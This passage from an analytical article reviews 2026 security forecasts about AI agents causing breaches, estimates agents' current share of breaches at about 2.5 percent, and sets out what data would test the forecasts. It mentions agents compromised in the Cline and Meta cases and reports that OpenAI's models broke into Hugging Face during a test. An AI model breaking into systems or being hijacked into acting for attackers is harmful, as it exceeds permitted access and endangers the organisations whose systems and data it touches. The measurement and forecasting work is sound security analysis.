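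The forecast also started from the doubtful premise that people were the primary target. In Verizon's data, attackers affected servers more often than people, and software flaws were the most common way in before 2026 began. People came first only on some measures, such as IBM's ranking of how attackers get in. Verizon found that people contributed unintentionally to 62 percent of breaches, but that figure includes mistakes as well as deception.

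The final figures will come in 2027. Verizon's next report should cover November 2025 to October 2026 if it keeps its usual calendar, and Mandiant's should cover 2026. Unless the reports add a category for agents, readers will be able to confirm that deception of people remained common but not measure how much less often agents were deceived.

Forrester predicted that a company's own agents would cause a public breach in 2026 and that the company would dismiss employees as a result. In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, although this happened during a test rather than ordinary business work. The break-in gives some support to the prediction of a breach, but the prediction of dismissals depends on whether OpenAI dismissed anyone because of it.

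### Forecasters' reviews of their own predictions

TrendAI judged its own twelve predictions for 2026 and rated four as full successes and six as partial ones. Its success rate is 33 percent counting only the full successes and 83 percent counting both. Heute (2026) reports that the developments TrendAI observed included compromised AI agents, new openings for attack through AI gateways and MCP servers, and flaws in AI-written code. The Cline and Meta cases show that agents were compromised in 2026, but they don't establish how often this happened.

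Fortinet also assessed its own predictions. Manky writes that events in 2026 supported the company's expectation that automation and specialisation would help criminals expand their operations, but the article gives no tally of successes and failures. A prediction that criminals will become more efficient is also hard to get wrong, because almost any new criminal tool supports it.

A stricter review would use a measure chosen in advance, and someone other than the forecaster would do the scoring. Even the starting values in Gartner's April forecasts are Gartner's own figures.

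### How far away the later forecasts are

Gartner expects a quarter of breaches to come through agents by 2028. No breach report gives the present share, but two of the surveys allow a rough estimate. If 20 percent of breached organisations had a breach of an AI system, as in IBM's study, and one in eight AI breaches was linked to agents, as in HiddenLayer's survey, then:

0.20 × 1/8 = 2.5 percent

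This could be far off. The surveys had different respondents and may define an AI breach differently. IBM counted organisations, while Gartner's forecast is about breaches. Some of the agents in HiddenLayer's survey may have caused breaches without any attacker being involved, and many hijackings may have gone unnoticed.

The agents' share would have to grow tenfold from 2.5 percent to reach Gartner's figure, or slightly more than double every year for the roughly three years between the survey period and 2028. IBM's figure for all AI breaches grew by a factor of about 1.5 in its latest year. At that pace, the agents' share would reach about 9 percent in 2028, although it could grow faster if agents replaced simpler AI applications.

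Gartner's broader 2024 wording would be easier to satisfy, because it could also count some of the breaches that IBM calls AI-enabled.

| Forecast | Nearest present figure | Missing data |
|---|---|---|
| Gartner: a quarter of breaches come through agents by 2028 | Roughly 2.5%, from two surveys | Breach records that note the agent's role |
| Gartner: half of incident response effort goes to custom-built AI applications by 2028 | None | Investigators' hours, divided by the type of system involved |
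| Gartner: a quarter of generative AI applications have at least five minor incidents a year by 2028 | 9% in 2025 | A figure for 2026 on the same basis |
| Gerry: agents become the leading way in (no date) | Software flaws lead with 31% to 32% | A separate entry for agents |
| TrendAI: criminals price compromised systems by their AI access by the end of 2027 | The average advertised price of an AI account more than doubled in 2026 | Prices of similar systems with and without AI access |

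In his forecast to Axios, Dave Gerry of Bugcrowd contrasted agents with people, but by Verizon's and Mandiant's counts, agents would also have to overtake software flaws to become the most common way for attackers to get in. Even if every phishing breach came through an agent instead, agents would account for 16 percent in Verizon's ranking, about half the share of software flaws.

Mandiant already tracks the hours it spends on investigations, so it could test Gartner's forecast about effort by recording which hours went to AI applications. To test the forecast about breaches, investigators would need more detailed records, showing whether the attacker first got in through an agent or used one later, whose credentials the attacker used, and what the agent had read before it acted.
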